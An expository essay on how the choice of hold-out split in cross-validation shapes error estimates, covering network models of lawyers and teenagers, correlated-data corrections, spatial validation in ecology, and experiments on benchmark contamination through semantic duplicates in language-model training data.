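In the teenagers' network, the clustering model does well when random batches are held out, but when all of a girl's friendships are hidden, it keeps only about a twentieth of its advantage over the edges-only model, which predicts from density alone. In the lawyers' network, it keeps about a fifth. The lawyers' covariate model keeps 95%, which makes sense because a partner's office and practice are still on record when the partner's collaborations are hidden.

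The choice of hold-out also reverses a ranking. In the lawyer network, the clustering model beats the covariate model when single pairs or random batches are hidden, but loses to it when whole nodes are hidden. Yin and colleagues describe the rankings as largely consistent across hold-outs and metrics, which is fair for the top models but not for these two. Which of the two is better depends on whether the user wants to fill gaps in the records of known partners or predict whom a new partner will work with.

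AIC and BIC, the usual alternatives to HOPE, don't settle this either. Both scores combine a model's fit to the data with a penalty for each parameter, and lower is better. They disagree on these two models, with AIC lower for the covariate model (514 against 524) and BIC lower for the clustering model (533 against 541). Neither score refers to a prediction task, and both rest on large-sample arguments that are doubtful for an ERGM. BIC's penalty for each parameter also depends on the number of independent observations, which is hard to define when the ties depend on each other.

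### Reading the fall

A large fall in score from pair to node hold-out means that the predictions relied on neighbouring ties, especially other ties of the same person. Yin and colleagues recommend comparing the two scores to judge which mechanisms matter in a network. If the predictions relied mainly on recorded covariates, the scores would be close. For the teenagers they are far apart, and Yin and colleagues conclude that the structure around each girl is largely emergent, meaning that it arises from other friendships rather than from the girls' recorded traits.

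The first half of that claim is safer than the second. The fall shows where the model got its information, but not how the friendships came about. Unrecorded similarity, like the school year in the earlier example, could produce the same fall, because a girl's visible friendships would hint at her year and hiding them all would remove that clue.

The score can fall even in a model whose ties are independent. In the β-model, each person has their own parameter, and hiding all of a person's ties leaves no data to estimate it. So pair and node hold-outs can give different scores even though hiding and deleting are equivalent for independent ties. The scores should be close if the same few parameters apply to everyone and the covariates stay visible.

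A small fall doesn't show that a model is good, either. The teenagers' covariate model drops only from 0.086 to 0.081, but its score was already so low that it had little room to fall. The fall has to be interpreted alongside the score before it and the score of a model that uses only the density. The same caution applies to the split gap, the nearest equivalent for an AI model tested on a benchmark.

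### The choice of score

The results so far use accuracy on true ties, and other scores can lead to different conclusions. Overall accuracy also counts pairs without a tie, so in a sparse network it mostly measures how rare ties are. Among the teenagers, 94% of pairs are not friends, so a rule that predicts no friendships would score 0.940. The best model scores 0.938 with single pairs hidden. Among the lawyers, the same rule would score 0.817, against 0.794 for the best model.

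Total squared loss is more informative. It adds up the squared difference between each predicted probability and the true value, so lower is better, and confident mistakes add more to it than less confident ones. Predicting no ties among the lawyers would give a loss of 115, one for each missed tie. The model with both clustering and covariates has a loss of 66.3 when single pairs are hidden.

Node hold-out hides each pair twice, once for each person, so its raw loss counts every pair twice. The notes to both tables say that Yin and colleagues rescaled the node figures by 2 to allow for this, but they don't seem to have treated the two tables the same way.

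The edges-only model provides a check, because its loss should be close to the number of pairs times p(1 − p), where p is the density. This is 94.0 for the lawyers and 69.5 for the teenagers. The published node figures are 95.0 and 140.2, so the lawyers' figure is on the corrected scale and the teenagers' is about twice what it should be.

| Teenagers | Loss, random batch hidden | Loss, node hidden, as published | Loss, node hidden, halved |
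|---|---|---|---|
| Edges only | 69.5 | 140.2 | 70.1 |
| Clustering | 43.4 | 136.9 | 68.4 |
| Covariates | 68.0 | 137.5 | 68.7 |
| Both | 42.7 | 132.8 | 66.4 |

As published, the figures would mean that the clustering model's loss more than triples when whole nodes are hidden. With the hidden-node figures halved, it rises by 58%. The resulting loss is still poor, only a little below the edges-only model's 70.1, but the edges-only model's loss no longer appears to double for no reason. Halving does not change the order of the models within the column.

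Other scores concern the shape of the network. Yin and colleagues calculate how central each person is in every simulated network and compare this with the real network. Their coefficient equals 1 for perfect agreement and falls below 0 when the errors exceed the real variation between people. This score is nearly useless for the lawyers' network when only one pair is hidden at a time, because 629 of the 630 values in each simulated network are the real ones and every model therefore scores at least 0.996.

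Hiding whole nodes separates the models better, but their ranking depends on the measure. For betweenness, which measures how often a person lies on the shortest paths between others, the teenagers' clustering model scores 0.864 and the edges-only model 0.477. For eigenvector centrality, which measures how far a person belongs to the network's main core, the clustering model does worse, at 0.766 against 0.857. A researcher studying who carries news between groups would therefore choose the clustering model, but one studying who belongs to the core might not, at least for newcomers.

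### How much two small networks can show

The lawyer network and the teenager network are each a single observation. Every fit uses nearly the same visible data, so the 18 batches or 36 nodes are not independent tests. Repeating the random division would show how much the score depends on the division, but not how much the score would change in another law firm.

*Graphon-Level Bayesian Predictive Synthesis for Random Network* compares methods on a graph of 61 nodes and calculates uncertainty both from repeated splits and from resampling the nodes. Resampling the nodes gives intervals two to three times as wide. With those intervals, all but one of the comparisons are compatible with no difference between the methods.

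The tables for the lawyers and the teenagers have no intervals. The teenagers' fall from 0.457 to 0.076 is probably too large to be due to chance. The choice between the lawyers' two most complicated models is less clear. The fifth model allows litigators, for instance, to favour each other more than corporate lawyers do. Several of its extra terms are statistically significant, and it has the better AIC. The simpler fourth model has the lower squared loss under all three hold-outs, but the difference is only 66.3 against 66.5 when single pairs are hidden. The fifth model is more accurate on true ties under all three, again narrowly.

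Yin and colleagues prefer the fourth model because it predicts about as well with fewer parameters, and they argue that we should be suspicious of significant effects that add nothing to prediction. That seems sensible, but it also reflects their preference for simplicity, since the scores alone are not enough to choose a model.

Small networks also make fitting harder. The fifth model has a separate parameter for ties between women, but only three of the 36 lawyers are women, which gives three pairs. Even with no data hidden, the parameter's estimate is 0.59 with a standard error of 1.35. Holding out one of the women hides two of the three pairs, and the estimate then depends almost entirely on the third.

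Sometimes a hold-out makes a parameter impossible to estimate. *A Tale of Two Datasets* (Krivitsky, Coletti and Hens, 2023) gives an example with many separate three-person networks and a model that counts ties, pairs of ties that share a person, and triangles. The three parameters can be estimated from complete data, but not if the value of one of the three possible ties is hidden in every network, however many networks there are.

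The case resembles the researchers' own data on physical contact within Belgian households. One survey recorded the contacts of a single member in each of 1,463 households. One person's contacts never show whether two other members touched each other, so that survey has almost no information on triangles. The researchers got that information from a second survey, which covered 317 households completely. The same problem limits how much a HOPE batch can hide. Hiding one lawyer at a time leaves plenty of complete triangles among the other 35, but hiding most of the firm at once would not.

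Contacts in one home are almost unrelated to contacts in another, so Krivitsky and colleagues could treat the households as independent observations and look for patterns in the model's errors across them, much as in ordinary regression. That isn't possible with the law firm, which is a single network. In such cases, they note, any check on how well the findings generalise has to work within that network.

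## Which prediction error a held-out score estimates

Hiding random pairs and hiding whole people gave different scores for the clustering model of the lawyers, because the two tests require different predictions. The same happens with any data that come in groups or lie close together in space. Statisticians have worked out when a cross-validation score estimates the error the researcher wants to know.

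### The match condition

Researchers often assume that correlated data rule out ordinary cross-validation. Rabinowicz and Rosset (2020), in *Cross-Validation for Correlated Data*, show that this is too strict. Let (xₖ, yₖ) be the input and answer of a held-out point, T₋ₖ the data left for training, and (x*, y*) a point that the model will have to predict later. Cross-validation is unbiased if, for every k,

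{(xₖ, yₖ), T₋ₖ} has the same joint distribution as {(x*, y*), T},

where T is a training set of the same size as T₋ₖ. If the inputs come from the same source in both cases, the condition shortens to

P(yₖ | xₖ, T₋ₖ) = P(y* | x*, T₋ₖ).

The training data must therefore carry as much information about the held-out answer as about the future one. The data can be correlated to any degree, as long as the held-out points relate to the training data in the same way the future points will. An "unbiased" score equals the true error on average over many datasets, but the score from any single dataset can still be far off.

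The condition is sufficient but not necessary. A model that ignores its training data and always gives the same prediction will score the same whatever the split.

### Known patients and new patients

A hypothetical clinic predicts a patient's next blood pressure reading. Patients' averages vary around a known population average with variance 1, and each patient's readings vary around that patient's average, also with variance 1. Each patient has five readings, so holding out one leaves four for training.

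Suppose the four readings are on average 1.5 above the population average. Part of that excess is noise, so the best prediction for the next reading is only 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2 above it. The factor 0.8 is the variance between patients divided by the variance of a four-reading average, 1 / (1 + 1/4). After four readings, the remaining uncertainty about the patient's own average has a variance of 1 / (1 + 4) = 0.2. The new reading adds a noise variance of 1, so the expected squared error is 0.2 + 1 = 1.2.

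A new patient has no readings, so the best prediction is the population average. The expected squared error is then the variance between patients plus the noise variance, 1 + 1 = 2.0.

| What the clinic wants to predict | True error | Score if single readings are held out | Score if whole patients are held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another reading of a known patient | 1.2 | 1.2 | 2.0, too high by 0.8 |
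| The first reading of a new patient | 2.0 | 1.2, too low by 0.8 | 2.0 |

Each split is right for one question and wrong for the other, by the same amount. (Once the clinic trains on all five readings, its error for known patients drops a little further, to 1.17. Rabinowicz and Rosset set this small effect of training size aside.)

Most of the reduction in error comes from the first few related points. With m earlier readings, the error is 1 + 1 / (1 + m), so it falls from 2.0 to 1.5 after one reading and to 1.33 after two. A split that leaves just one reading per patient in the training data therefore gives a much lower error than a test on new patients would.

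Many real tasks lie between the two rows of the table. If 30% of next month's readings come from new patients, the expected error is 0.7 × 1.2 + 0.3 × 2.0 = 1.44, which neither split alone estimates. Even for known patients, the held-out score may not estimate the right error if the clinic wants to predict readings a year from now. Rabinowicz and Rosset give the example of data collected in several cities at one point in time and used for predictions in the same cities later. The held-out points were collected at the same time as the training data, unlike the points to be predicted.

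### Correcting the score instead of the split

A researcher who has the wrong split for the question can change the split or correct the score. Rabinowicz and Rosset favour the correction. For squared error it is

correction = (B_new − B_cv) + (V_new − V_cv) + 2(C_cv − C_new).

B is the squared bias of the predictions, V is their variance, and C is the covariance between the predictions and the true answers. The label "cv" refers to the held-out points, and "new" refers to the points to be predicted later.

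In the clinic, both kinds of prediction are right on average, so the B terms vanish. The predictions for held-out readings have variance 0.8² × 1.25 = 0.8, while the prediction for a new patient is always the same and has variance 0. The covariance with the true answers is 0.8 for held-out readings and 0 for new patients. The correction is therefore

0 + (0 − 0.8) + 2 × (0.8 − 0) = 0.8,

and it turns the score of 1.2 into the right answer for new patients, 2.0.

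Rabinowicz and Rosset also give a shorter version that keeps only the covariance terms. It applies when the model weights its training data the same way for held-out and future points. In the clinic example, it would give a correction of 1.6 and an error of 2.8. A clinic would have this error if it treated someone else's four readings as a new patient's own, and it would do better by predicting the population average.

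The score is still biased even if the model doesn't use the patient's identity. Suppose the clinic doesn't know the population average and predicts every reading with the mean of all training readings. That mean includes the patient's four other readings, which pull it towards the held-out one. With ten patients, the score underestimates the error for new patients by 0.16. With 100 patients, the bias shrinks to 0.016.

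On real data, the correction can change which model is chosen. Rabinowicz and Rosset used purchases from a shop's Black Friday sale to predict how much customers would spend. They trained three models on all the transactions of 100 customers, tested them on 900 other customers, and repeated this 50 times. The best model used only the product category. It also had the best corrected score, but under ordinary cross-validation a model that added customer details such as age and gender scored better. This is probably because, with only 100 customers, such details help a model fit the habits of particular people, and those habits reappear in the transactions that cross-validation holds out.

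The correction needs an estimate of how strongly the data are correlated, and its short formula works only for models whose predictions are weighted sums of the training answers. It also doesn't reduce how much the score varies from one dataset to the next. In a simulation with eight groups of 50 observations, the corrected score averaged about 60.1 against a true error of 60.0, but its standard deviation across datasets was 12 to 13.

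Holding out whole groups requires only knowing what the groups are. Rabinowicz and Rosset object that the groups then determine the number of folds, and that the score can be biased if groups differ a lot in size or in kind. This objection is relevant to the shop, whose customers made between 5 and 1,025 purchases each. But for a model that takes a lot of computation to retrain or can't be written as a formula, a group split may be the only practical choice.

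### Classification and deep learning

Squared error doesn't suit a model that answers yes or no. Yuval and Rosset (2025), in *Cross Validation for Correlated Data in Regression and Classification Models*, show that the match condition holds for any way of scoring errors. They also derive the bias for a wide class of scores, including every score that averages a loss over yes-or-no answers. For the plain error rate, with answers and predictions coded as 0 and 1, it is

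correction = 2(C_cv − C_new).

Suppose half of all photographs show a smile and a model predicts a smile half the time. If it is right on 90% of held-out photographs, the covariance between predictions and answers is 0.20. If it is right on only 80% of photographs of new people, the covariance is 0.15. The correction is 2 × (0.20 − 0.15) = 0.10, which equals the ten-percentage-point drop in accuracy. Like the short formula above, this one assumes that the model's predictions have the same overall distribution in both situations.

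In practice, nobody knows the covariance for new people, so Yuval and Rosset estimate the correction by simulation. They fit a model of how the answers vary within and between groups, draw artificial answers from it, retrain the predictive model on those, and measure how closely the predictions follow the held-out answers. Retraining a deep network hundreds of times would take too long, so they either refit only its last layer or restart training from the fitted network and stop early. They expect both shortcuts to underestimate the bias.

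They tested the last-layer version on a real smile-detection task, using a public collection of celebrity photographs. Each run trained a network on about 2,000 images of 100 people and measured its true error on 900 others. Across 200 runs, the correction closed most of the gap between the ordinary cross-validation score and the true error.

In a simulation with ten entities observed on five days, Yuval and Rosset compared three models that used two, seven or all ten of the available inputs. For predictions about new entities on new days, ordinary cross-validation ranked the models in the reverse of their true order, while the corrected score ranked them correctly. The wrong split can therefore change the ranking of models as well as their scores.

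### Network splits that leave pairs out

HOPE keeps hidden edge variables in the model, but most cross-validation methods for networks leave them out. Leaving them out is valid if ties are independent given some unobserved traits of the nodes. The standard example is the stochastic block model, in which each node belongs to an unobserved community and the probability of a tie depends only on the two nodes' communities.

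As in the β-model, the visible ties matter only as evidence about the traits. *CID Models on Real-world Social Networks and Goodness of Fit Measurements* (Kim, Kwon and colleagues, 2018) describes the case where the trait is a position in an imaginary social space. If Ana is tied to Ben and Ben to Chloe, then Ana and Chloe can't be very far apart, so a tie between them is more likely. Once the model has estimated everyone's position, it can give the probability of a tie between any hidden pair without filling in missing values first.

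The simplest such split is edge sampling, which Li, Levina and Zhu (2019) introduced in *Network cross-validation by edge sampling*. It hides each pair with a fixed probability, say 0.1, whether or not the pair is tied. It then sets the hidden entries of the adjacency matrix to zero and divides the whole matrix by 0.9 to make up for the lost ties. Keeping only the few strongest patterns in the matrix replaces the zeros with estimates. The researcher fits the candidate models to this completed matrix and scores them on the hidden pairs. The method assumes that ties are independent given a matrix of tie probabilities, and that a few patterns account for most of that matrix. In a block model with three communities, for example, three patterns are enough.

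Chen and Lei (2014), in *Network Cross-Validation for Determining the Number of Communities in Network Data*, divide the people into groups and hide every pair within one group. The pairs that connect its members to everyone else stay visible, and these are enough to estimate each member's community. Given the communities, the hidden pairs are independent of the visible ones. Chen and Lei prove that, under mild conditions, the method almost never chooses too few communities in a large network, but they have no such guarantee against choosing too many.

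*Network Cross-Validation and Model Selection via Subsampling* (Chakrabarty, Sengupta and Chen, 2025) presents NETCROP, the newest of the three methods. It picks some people at random as an overlap and divides the rest into parts. Each training network consists of the overlap and one part, and each test pair consists of two people from different parts. Separate fits may label the same community differently, so the method uses the people in the overlap to match the labels. Training on small networks makes the method fast. It assumes that ties are independent given the model's parameters, which include the hidden traits.

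For the 36 lawyers, with 630 pairs, the three splits might look like this:

| Split | Pairs hidden at a time | Visible values for each person in a hidden pair |
|---|---|---|
| Edge sampling, with a tenth of pairs hidden | About 63 | About 31 of 35 |
| Blocks, with three groups of 12 | 66 | 24 of 35 |
| NETCROP, with an overlap of 6 and two parts of 15 | 225 | 20 of 35 |

In every row, both people in a hidden pair still have most of their other values visible, even under NETCROP, which hides far more than the other two splits. By the match condition, all three splits therefore estimate the error for missing ties among known people. They do not estimate the error for a newcomer, for whom the last column would be 0.

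### Why triangle terms break these splits

In an ERGM with a triangle term, ties stay dependent even when every parameter is known, because the probability of a tie depends on how many friends the two people have in common. The traits of the two people in a hidden pair therefore don't determine a single probability of a tie between them.

Each of the three methods then makes a different error. Edge sampling divides by 0.9 because a tenth of the ties are missing. This corrects the number of ties but leaves too few triangles, because a triangle stays whole only if all three sides are visible, which has a probability of 0.9³, or 0.73. With Chen and Lei's blocks, a quarter of all sets of three lawyers have at least one hidden side. NETCROP fits its models to subnetworks as if the remaining people didn't exist. For a triangle model, this is the same mistake as deleting Chloe in the three-person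 example.

Block models can also produce many triangles, as the example of school years showed, and none of this makes them inferior to ERGMs. A researcher who finds a block model plausible can use the simpler splits, but should have reasons for that choice beyond convenience, because independence given the traits is a claim about how the ties formed.

### When a split separates too much

So far the problem has mostly been tests that are too easy, but ecologists have argued for years about tests that are too hard. They measure quantities such as forest biomass at scattered plots, train a model to predict them from satellite and climate data, and use it to map a whole region. Plots close to each other tend to be alike, which statisticians call spatial autocorrelation, so a plot held out at random often has a nearly identical neighbor in the training data.

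Roberts, Lahoz-Monfort and colleagues (2017) warned that researchers who ignore such structure seriously underestimate their errors. The usual remedy is blocking, which means dividing the map into blocks and holding out a whole block at a time. Ploton, Mortier and colleagues (2020) argued for blocking in *Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale ecological mapping models*, using an inventory of 11.8 million trees in central Africa. When they ignored location in splitting the data, their model seemed to explain about half the variation in biomass (an R² of 0.53). With spatial splits, R² fell as low as 0.14.

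Wadoux and colleagues replied a year later in *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy* (2021). They argue that a map's accuracy is its average error over all its locations, many of which lie near a training plot. Blocking removes neighbours that the model will have when it draws the map, so the estimated error is too high. They recommend measuring new plots at locations drawn at random from the whole map. The average error at these plots is an unbiased estimate of the map's error, however strong the autocorrelation.

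The two camps disagree more about which question to ask than about the facts. Wadoux and colleagues also found ordinary cross-validation deficient when the training plots are clustered, which is the problem Ploton and colleagues had pointed to. Someone who wants to apply the model to a forest with no plots has good reason to hold out whole blocks. It is a mistake to treat either split as the default. Rabinowicz and Rosset make the same criticism on theoretical grounds, and add that separating the blocks often means discarding training data, and that holding out a block at the edge of the map forces the model to extrapolate even if the real task doesn't require it.

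Random samples of new plots are often too expensive, and many ecological datasets are collections of whatever earlier researchers measured. For such cases, Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer (2026), in *Moving beyond spatial and random cross-validation in environmental modelling*, recommend measuring how far each location on the map is from its nearest training plot, then choosing the folds so that held-out plots are about as far from their nearest training plots.

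Suppose most of the map lies within 2 km of a plot, but a tenth of it is more than 20 km away. Then about a tenth of the held-out plots should also be more than 20 km from the nearest training plot. Matching only the average distance isn't enough, because a few very hard predictions can matter as much as many easy ones. *The CAST package for training and assessment of spatial prediction models* (2024) describes one version of the method, which holds out one plot at a time and drops nearby plots from the training data until the two sets of distances match.

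This is a usable form of the match condition. The full condition concerns the joint distribution of the data, which nobody can check, so researchers match the distance to the nearest training point instead. This substitute is crude, but it doesn't commit them to either extreme. The matched folds are almost random if the plots are spread evenly over the map, and are farther apart if the plots are clustered in parts of it.

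Another option is to keep the split and weight its results. *Assessing the performance of spatial cross-validation approaches* (2023) mentions a weighting scheme for regions where some areas have many more plots than others. The clinic's figure of 1.44 was the same kind of weighted result.

Linnenbrink and colleagues tested the idea on simulated biomass in the Amazon basin, where they knew the true value everywhere. They used four layouts of training plots, from evenly scattered to entirely outside the area to be mapped, and repeated each 100 times. Random folds underestimated the error when the plots were clustered. In every layout except the last, spatial blocks put held-out plots much farther from the training data than the locations to be mapped were. Distance-matched folds gave reliable estimates in the first three layouts.

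In the last layout, where the model had to map a region without any plots, every form of cross-validation, including the matched one, was too optimistic. A new region can differ from the old one in ways that distance doesn't capture, such as a combination of climate and soil that no training plot has. Rabinowicz and Rosset exclude this case from their theory because it breaks the assumption that the inputs come from the same source.

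Linnenbrink and colleagues therefore suggest limiting where the score applies, as well as adjusting the split. They compare each location's climate and satellite data with those of the training plots and apply the score only where the difference is no larger than it was during cross-validation. Random folds test the model only on plots that closely resemble its training data, so the high accuracy measured this way applies to a much smaller part of the map.

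## Evidence that benchmark items leak through their relatives

Ecologists can measure how far a test plot lies from the nearest training plot. Benchmark items have no physical locations, so researchers have to find out by experiment which relations between items affect a score. They usually train a model on relatives of some items, or leave those relatives out of training, and see how its accuracy changes. The effect ranges from zero to more than 20 points, and comparing seen with unseen items sometimes misses nearly all of it.

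### Shared authors and shared questions

Many older language benchmarks came from small groups of paid workers. In OpenBookQA, a set of school science questions, 84 people wrote the 5,457 examples, and one person wrote 24% of them. Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, tested whether a model trained on some authors' questions could answer those of others. They held out five authors at a time, trained the language model BERT on the rest, and compared its accuracy on the held-out questions with its accuracy on a random split of the same size. Accuracy was 12 to 23 points lower than on the random split for all five groups of authors they tried.

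The held-out authors might have written harder questions. To check this, Geva and colleagues took the most productive authors one at a time and moved 10% to 30% of the held-out author's examples into the training data, keeping its size constant. If the questions were just hard, training on a few more of them shouldn't help much. On OpenBookQA and on CommonsenseQA, which has 132 authors, accuracy rose quickly by 10 to 20 points, so sharing an author matters in those datasets. On MNLI, with 380 authors and over 400,000 examples, accuracy barely moved, so the differences between authors there are probably differences in difficulty.

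Items can also share a question. Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel (2020), in *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets*, examined three sets of factual questions whose creators had split them at random and left no exact duplicates. They checked 1,000 test questions from each by hand. Between 28% and 34% had a paraphrase with the same answer in the training data, usually differing by only a word or two. For Natural Questions, which consists of queries to a search engine, accuracy depended heavily on this overlap:

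| Method | All test questions | Paraphrase in training | Only the answer in training | Neither in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fusion-in-Decoder, which looks things up in Wikipedia | 51.4 | 71.3 | 48.3 | 34.5 |
| BART, which answers from memory | 26.5 | 67.6 | 10.2 | 0.8 |
| Copying the answer to the most similar training question | 26.7 | 69.4 | 7.0 | 0.0 |

A program that only copies answers does as well as BART overall, so BART's score doesn't show even modest knowledge of the world. Lewis and colleagues point out that common answers, such as countries and famous people, are likely to turn up in the training data, which leaves more obscure questions in the last column. This also explains some of the fall in scores from left to right.

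### Duplicates that filters miss

A person could search the training sets of these datasets. Current language models train on far more text, and their developers usually remove benchmark items by looking for matching strings of words. Spiesberger and colleagues tested how well this works on Olmo 3, an open model with published training data, which the Olmo team had already filtered.

Spiesberger and colleagues searched a 1% sample of the model's pretraining text (from the first and largest stage of training) and all the data from the later stages, about 260 gigabytes in total. They converted each benchmark item and each piece of training text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content. For each item, they kept the 0.1% of training texts with the most similar embeddings. A language model then judged 100 of these texts per item from each training dataset, and a second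 model rechecked the pairs the first had accepted.

Every item in MBPP, a benchmark of short Python exercises, had at least one semantic duplicate. So did 76% of the problems from CodeForces, a competitive programming site. The standard filters would have caught few of these duplicates. For CodeForces, the best single filter removed 6.5% of the duplicate pairs, and all the filters together removed 10.9%. For MBPP, all the filters together removed 0.6%.

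The search probably missed many duplicates because it covered only a hundredth of the pretraining data. The judge also missed up to 30% of pairs in which the training task was a more general version of the test task, but it wrongly accepted at most 5.5% of pairs that people had labelled non-duplicates.

On the other hand, the judges used a generous definition. For CodeForces, they also accepted training problems that give the main insight for a large part of the test problem, even if they don't give a full solution. For MBPP, they were instructed to compare the tasks and ignore the code. One accepted match for an exercise on the volume of a sphere is a C function that returns the wrong volume, because C rounds 4/3 down to 1. A count of duplicates therefore measures how common they are, but not how much they raise a score.

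### Training on duplicates of half a benchmark

To measure the effect on scores, Spiesberger and colleagues split each of three benchmarks into random halves. They fine-tuned Olmo 3 (trained it further) on duplicates of one half, the seen items, and tested it on the original items of both halves. They also tested it on a control benchmark from a similar field, where its score should also rise if the model had become better at the general skill.

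The first benchmark was MuSR, from which the study used 250 murder mysteries. For each mystery, a program builds a tree of facts and clues, a language model turns it into a long story, and the model under test must decide which of two suspects is guilty. The semantic duplicates were new stories written from the same trees, some with changes to details that don't affect the answer. The second benchmark, ZebraLogic, has 1,000 logic puzzles in which clues determine, for example, who owns which pet, and the third was MBPP. The control benchmarks were TrueDetective for MuSR, the science questions of ARC-Challenge for ZebraLogic, and the programming benchmark HumanEval for MBPP.

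| Benchmark | Fine-tuned on | Accuracy before (%) | Seen half after (%) | Unseen half after (%) | Control before and after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | Exact copies | 66.0 | 87.9 | 87.3 | 28.3, 27.7 |
| MuSR | New stories from the same trees | 66.0 | 85.8 | 86.2 | 28.3, 29.3 |
| ZebraLogic | Exact copies | 36.9 | 48.4 | 43.4 | 50.1, 49.5 |
| ZebraLogic | Paraphrases | 36.9 | 39.2 | 36.2 | 50.1, 49.3 |
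| ZebraLogic | Puzzles with shuffled clues, new categories and new wording | 36.9 | 28.0 | 28.4 | 50.1, 50.4 |
| MBPP | Exact copies | 46.4 | 63.0 | 48.8 | 55.3, 49.2 |
| MBPP | Semantic duplicates in Python | 46.4 | 55.1 | 53.6 | 55.3, 67.0 |

On MuSR, training on exact copies of 125 items added about 21 points both on those items and on the other 125. An auditor who knew which items were in the training data and compared the two halves would find a split gap of 0.6 points and conclude that contamination had made almost no difference.

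Sampling error doesn't change this conclusion. Each half has only 125 items, so its accuracy has a standard error of about 3 points, not the published figure of about 2.1, which would fit 250 items. The true gap could therefore be as large as 8 or 9 points, but the gain of 21 points is far outside the margin of error.

The comparison fails because the same program built all 250 mysteries, so the unseen half is related to the seen half. Any other split would also give a test set with relatives in the training data.

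Olmo 3 also seems to have learned a way of working through this kind of story, not just the answers. The fine-tuning data included worked reasoning by a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, which scores 91.6% on these mysteries. In a shorter run, Olmo 3 reached 87.1% after training on exact copies with that reasoning, but only 82.5% when the reasoning came from the weaker GPT-4.1 mini. A similar topic wasn't enough to produce the gain, since fine-tuning on the texts closest to MuSR in the training data, none of them duplicates, left accuracy between 65% and 69%.

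The 87% score is a fair estimate of performance on new mysteries from the same program, but not of reasoning about long texts in general. Spiesberger and colleagues call such a gain shallow generalization, meaning it extends to other items in the benchmark but not to related benchmarks. The flat control score supports that reading only weakly. Olmo 3 gets 28% on TrueDetective, where guessing would get about 24%, so the test may be too hard for the model to show any improvement.

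The results on ZebraLogic are less clear. Exact copies improved performance on the seen half more than on the unseen half, paraphrases had little effect, and the most heavily altered puzzles made the model worse. Spiesberger and colleagues tentatively suggest that the changes pushed both the puzzles and the worked reasoning too far from the originals.

The "unseen" half is also misnamed here, because at least 49.5% of the ZebraLogic test set was already in the data for Olmo 3's last training stage, word for word. Olmo 3's published score rose from 28.4% to 32.9% during that stage, and Spiesberger and colleagues think the copies are the likely reason. The Olmo team has since corrected the mistake.

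On MBPP, exact copies raised scores by 16.6 points on seen exercises and 2.4 on unseen ones, as most people would expect from memorization. Semantic duplicates raised scores on seen and unseen exercises by similar amounts, and also raised the HumanEval score by almost 12 points. Since HumanEval is a different benchmark, the model may have become somewhat better at writing Python, in which case part of its higher MBPP score reflects real ability.

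Training on exact copies doesn't always improve performance on other problems the way it did on MuSR. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) reports that small models, with up to 344 million parameters, memorized the MATH test problems included in their pretraining data and did not generalize. Those models were much smaller than Olmo 3, and the copies were mixed with ordinary web text, so we can't say which difference matters.

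### A smaller dose

Developers would not deliberately fine-tune on a set made up entirely of benchmark duplicates, so Spiesberger and colleagues ran a second experiment with a proportion of duplicates based on their search. For a given MBPP item, about 40% of the closest 0.1% of training texts were true duplicates, which is about 4 in every 10,000 training texts.

They applied this rate to MuSR, because the parts of Olmo 3's data they had searched contained no duplicates of it. The clean run used 10,000 ordinary fine-tuning examples. In the contaminated run, four semantic duplicates of each of the 125 seen mysteries replaced 500 of those examples. A third run used four exact copies of each instead. After ten passes through the data, the accuracies were:

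| Base model | Clean: seen, unseen (%) | Semantic duplicates: seen, unseen (%) | Exact copies: seen, unseen (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B | 52.5, 51.0 | 69.4, 62.4 | 75.5, 51.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.4, 59.0 | 73.6, 68.9 | 99.2, 65.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 62.3, 63.3 | 77.6, 74.7 | 100.0, 75.0 |

Semantic duplicates added 10 to 11 points on unseen items over the clean run in all three models. An auditor who compared seen with unseen items would again miss most of the effect. In Qwen3.5-9B, for instance, the duplicates added 15.3 points on seen items and 11.4 on unseen ones, so the gap grew by only 3.9 points, about a quarter of the gain on seen items. The share is also a quarter for Qwen3-8B and about a third for Olmo-3-7B.

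Exact copies produced gaps of 24 to 34 points in this experiment, because the models learned the copied mysteries almost by heart, but they had produced no gap in the first experiment. A large gap is therefore good evidence that a model has memorized particular items, but the lack of a gap doesn't show that the score is free of contamination.

There are reasons to be careful with the figure of 10 to 11 points. An earlier version of the paper, posted online as *soft contamination*, put the gain on held-out items at 13 to 19 points. The result for Olmo-3-7B is also fragile. Halfway through training, the contaminated and clean runs did equally well on unseen items, and part of the later difference came from the clean run falling from 57.4% to 51.0%.

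The amount of duplication is debatable. The rate comes from simple Python exercises, which many people write independently, whereas nobody found a natural duplicate of a MuSR mystery. Because the fine-tuning data included duplicates of all 125 seen items at once, 5% of it was murder mysteries. Spiesberger and colleagues, who chose the rate per item, regard it as conservative.

The effect of a given dose of leaked data in fine-tuning may not carry over to pretraining either. According to *How Much Can We Forget About Data Contamination?* (2025), a model can forget an example it has seen as many as 144 times if it then trains on enough other text, as many modern models do. A model has less training left in which to forget material from the last stages, such as the ZebraLogic puzzles in Olmo 3's data.

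### A shared form without a shared answer

In MuSR, one mystery helps with the next because the same kind of reasoning solves both. In *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) built a benchmark whose related items can't help each other in this way. Each of its 2,048 items, which Singh calls families, is a small programming task with one value left open. A task might be to list all records whose value is at least some threshold, which could be 3, 5, 7 or 9. A private registry determines which of the four is right, and nothing in the task reveals it. Singh ran the code for all four options to confirm that exactly one passed every hidden test.

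The families come in 64 structural shapes, such as filtering, ranking or adding up records, with 32 families per shape. Singh split the families in each shape into two halves and trained two adapters for each model and programming language. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that changes a model's behaviour. One adapter was trained on the private answers for the first half, and the other on those for the second. Each family therefore has one score from an adapter trained on its answer and one from an adapter that wasn't, so comparing the two cancels out differences in difficulty between families.

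| Model and language | Answer not in training (%) | Answer in training (%) | Effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, SQL | 24.83 | 28.05 | 3.22 |
| Mistral 7B, Python | 24.65 | 31.85 | 7.20 |
| Gemma 4 31B, SQL | 25.01 | 35.67 | 10.66 |
| Gemma 4 31B, Python | 24.98 | 29.24 | 4.26 |

Exposure raised the score in all four cases. Answers leaked even without the exact wording, since exposure also raised the score when Singh paraphrased the task (by 3.2 to 10.3 points) and when the tables or fields had new names (by 2.8 to 5.6 points).

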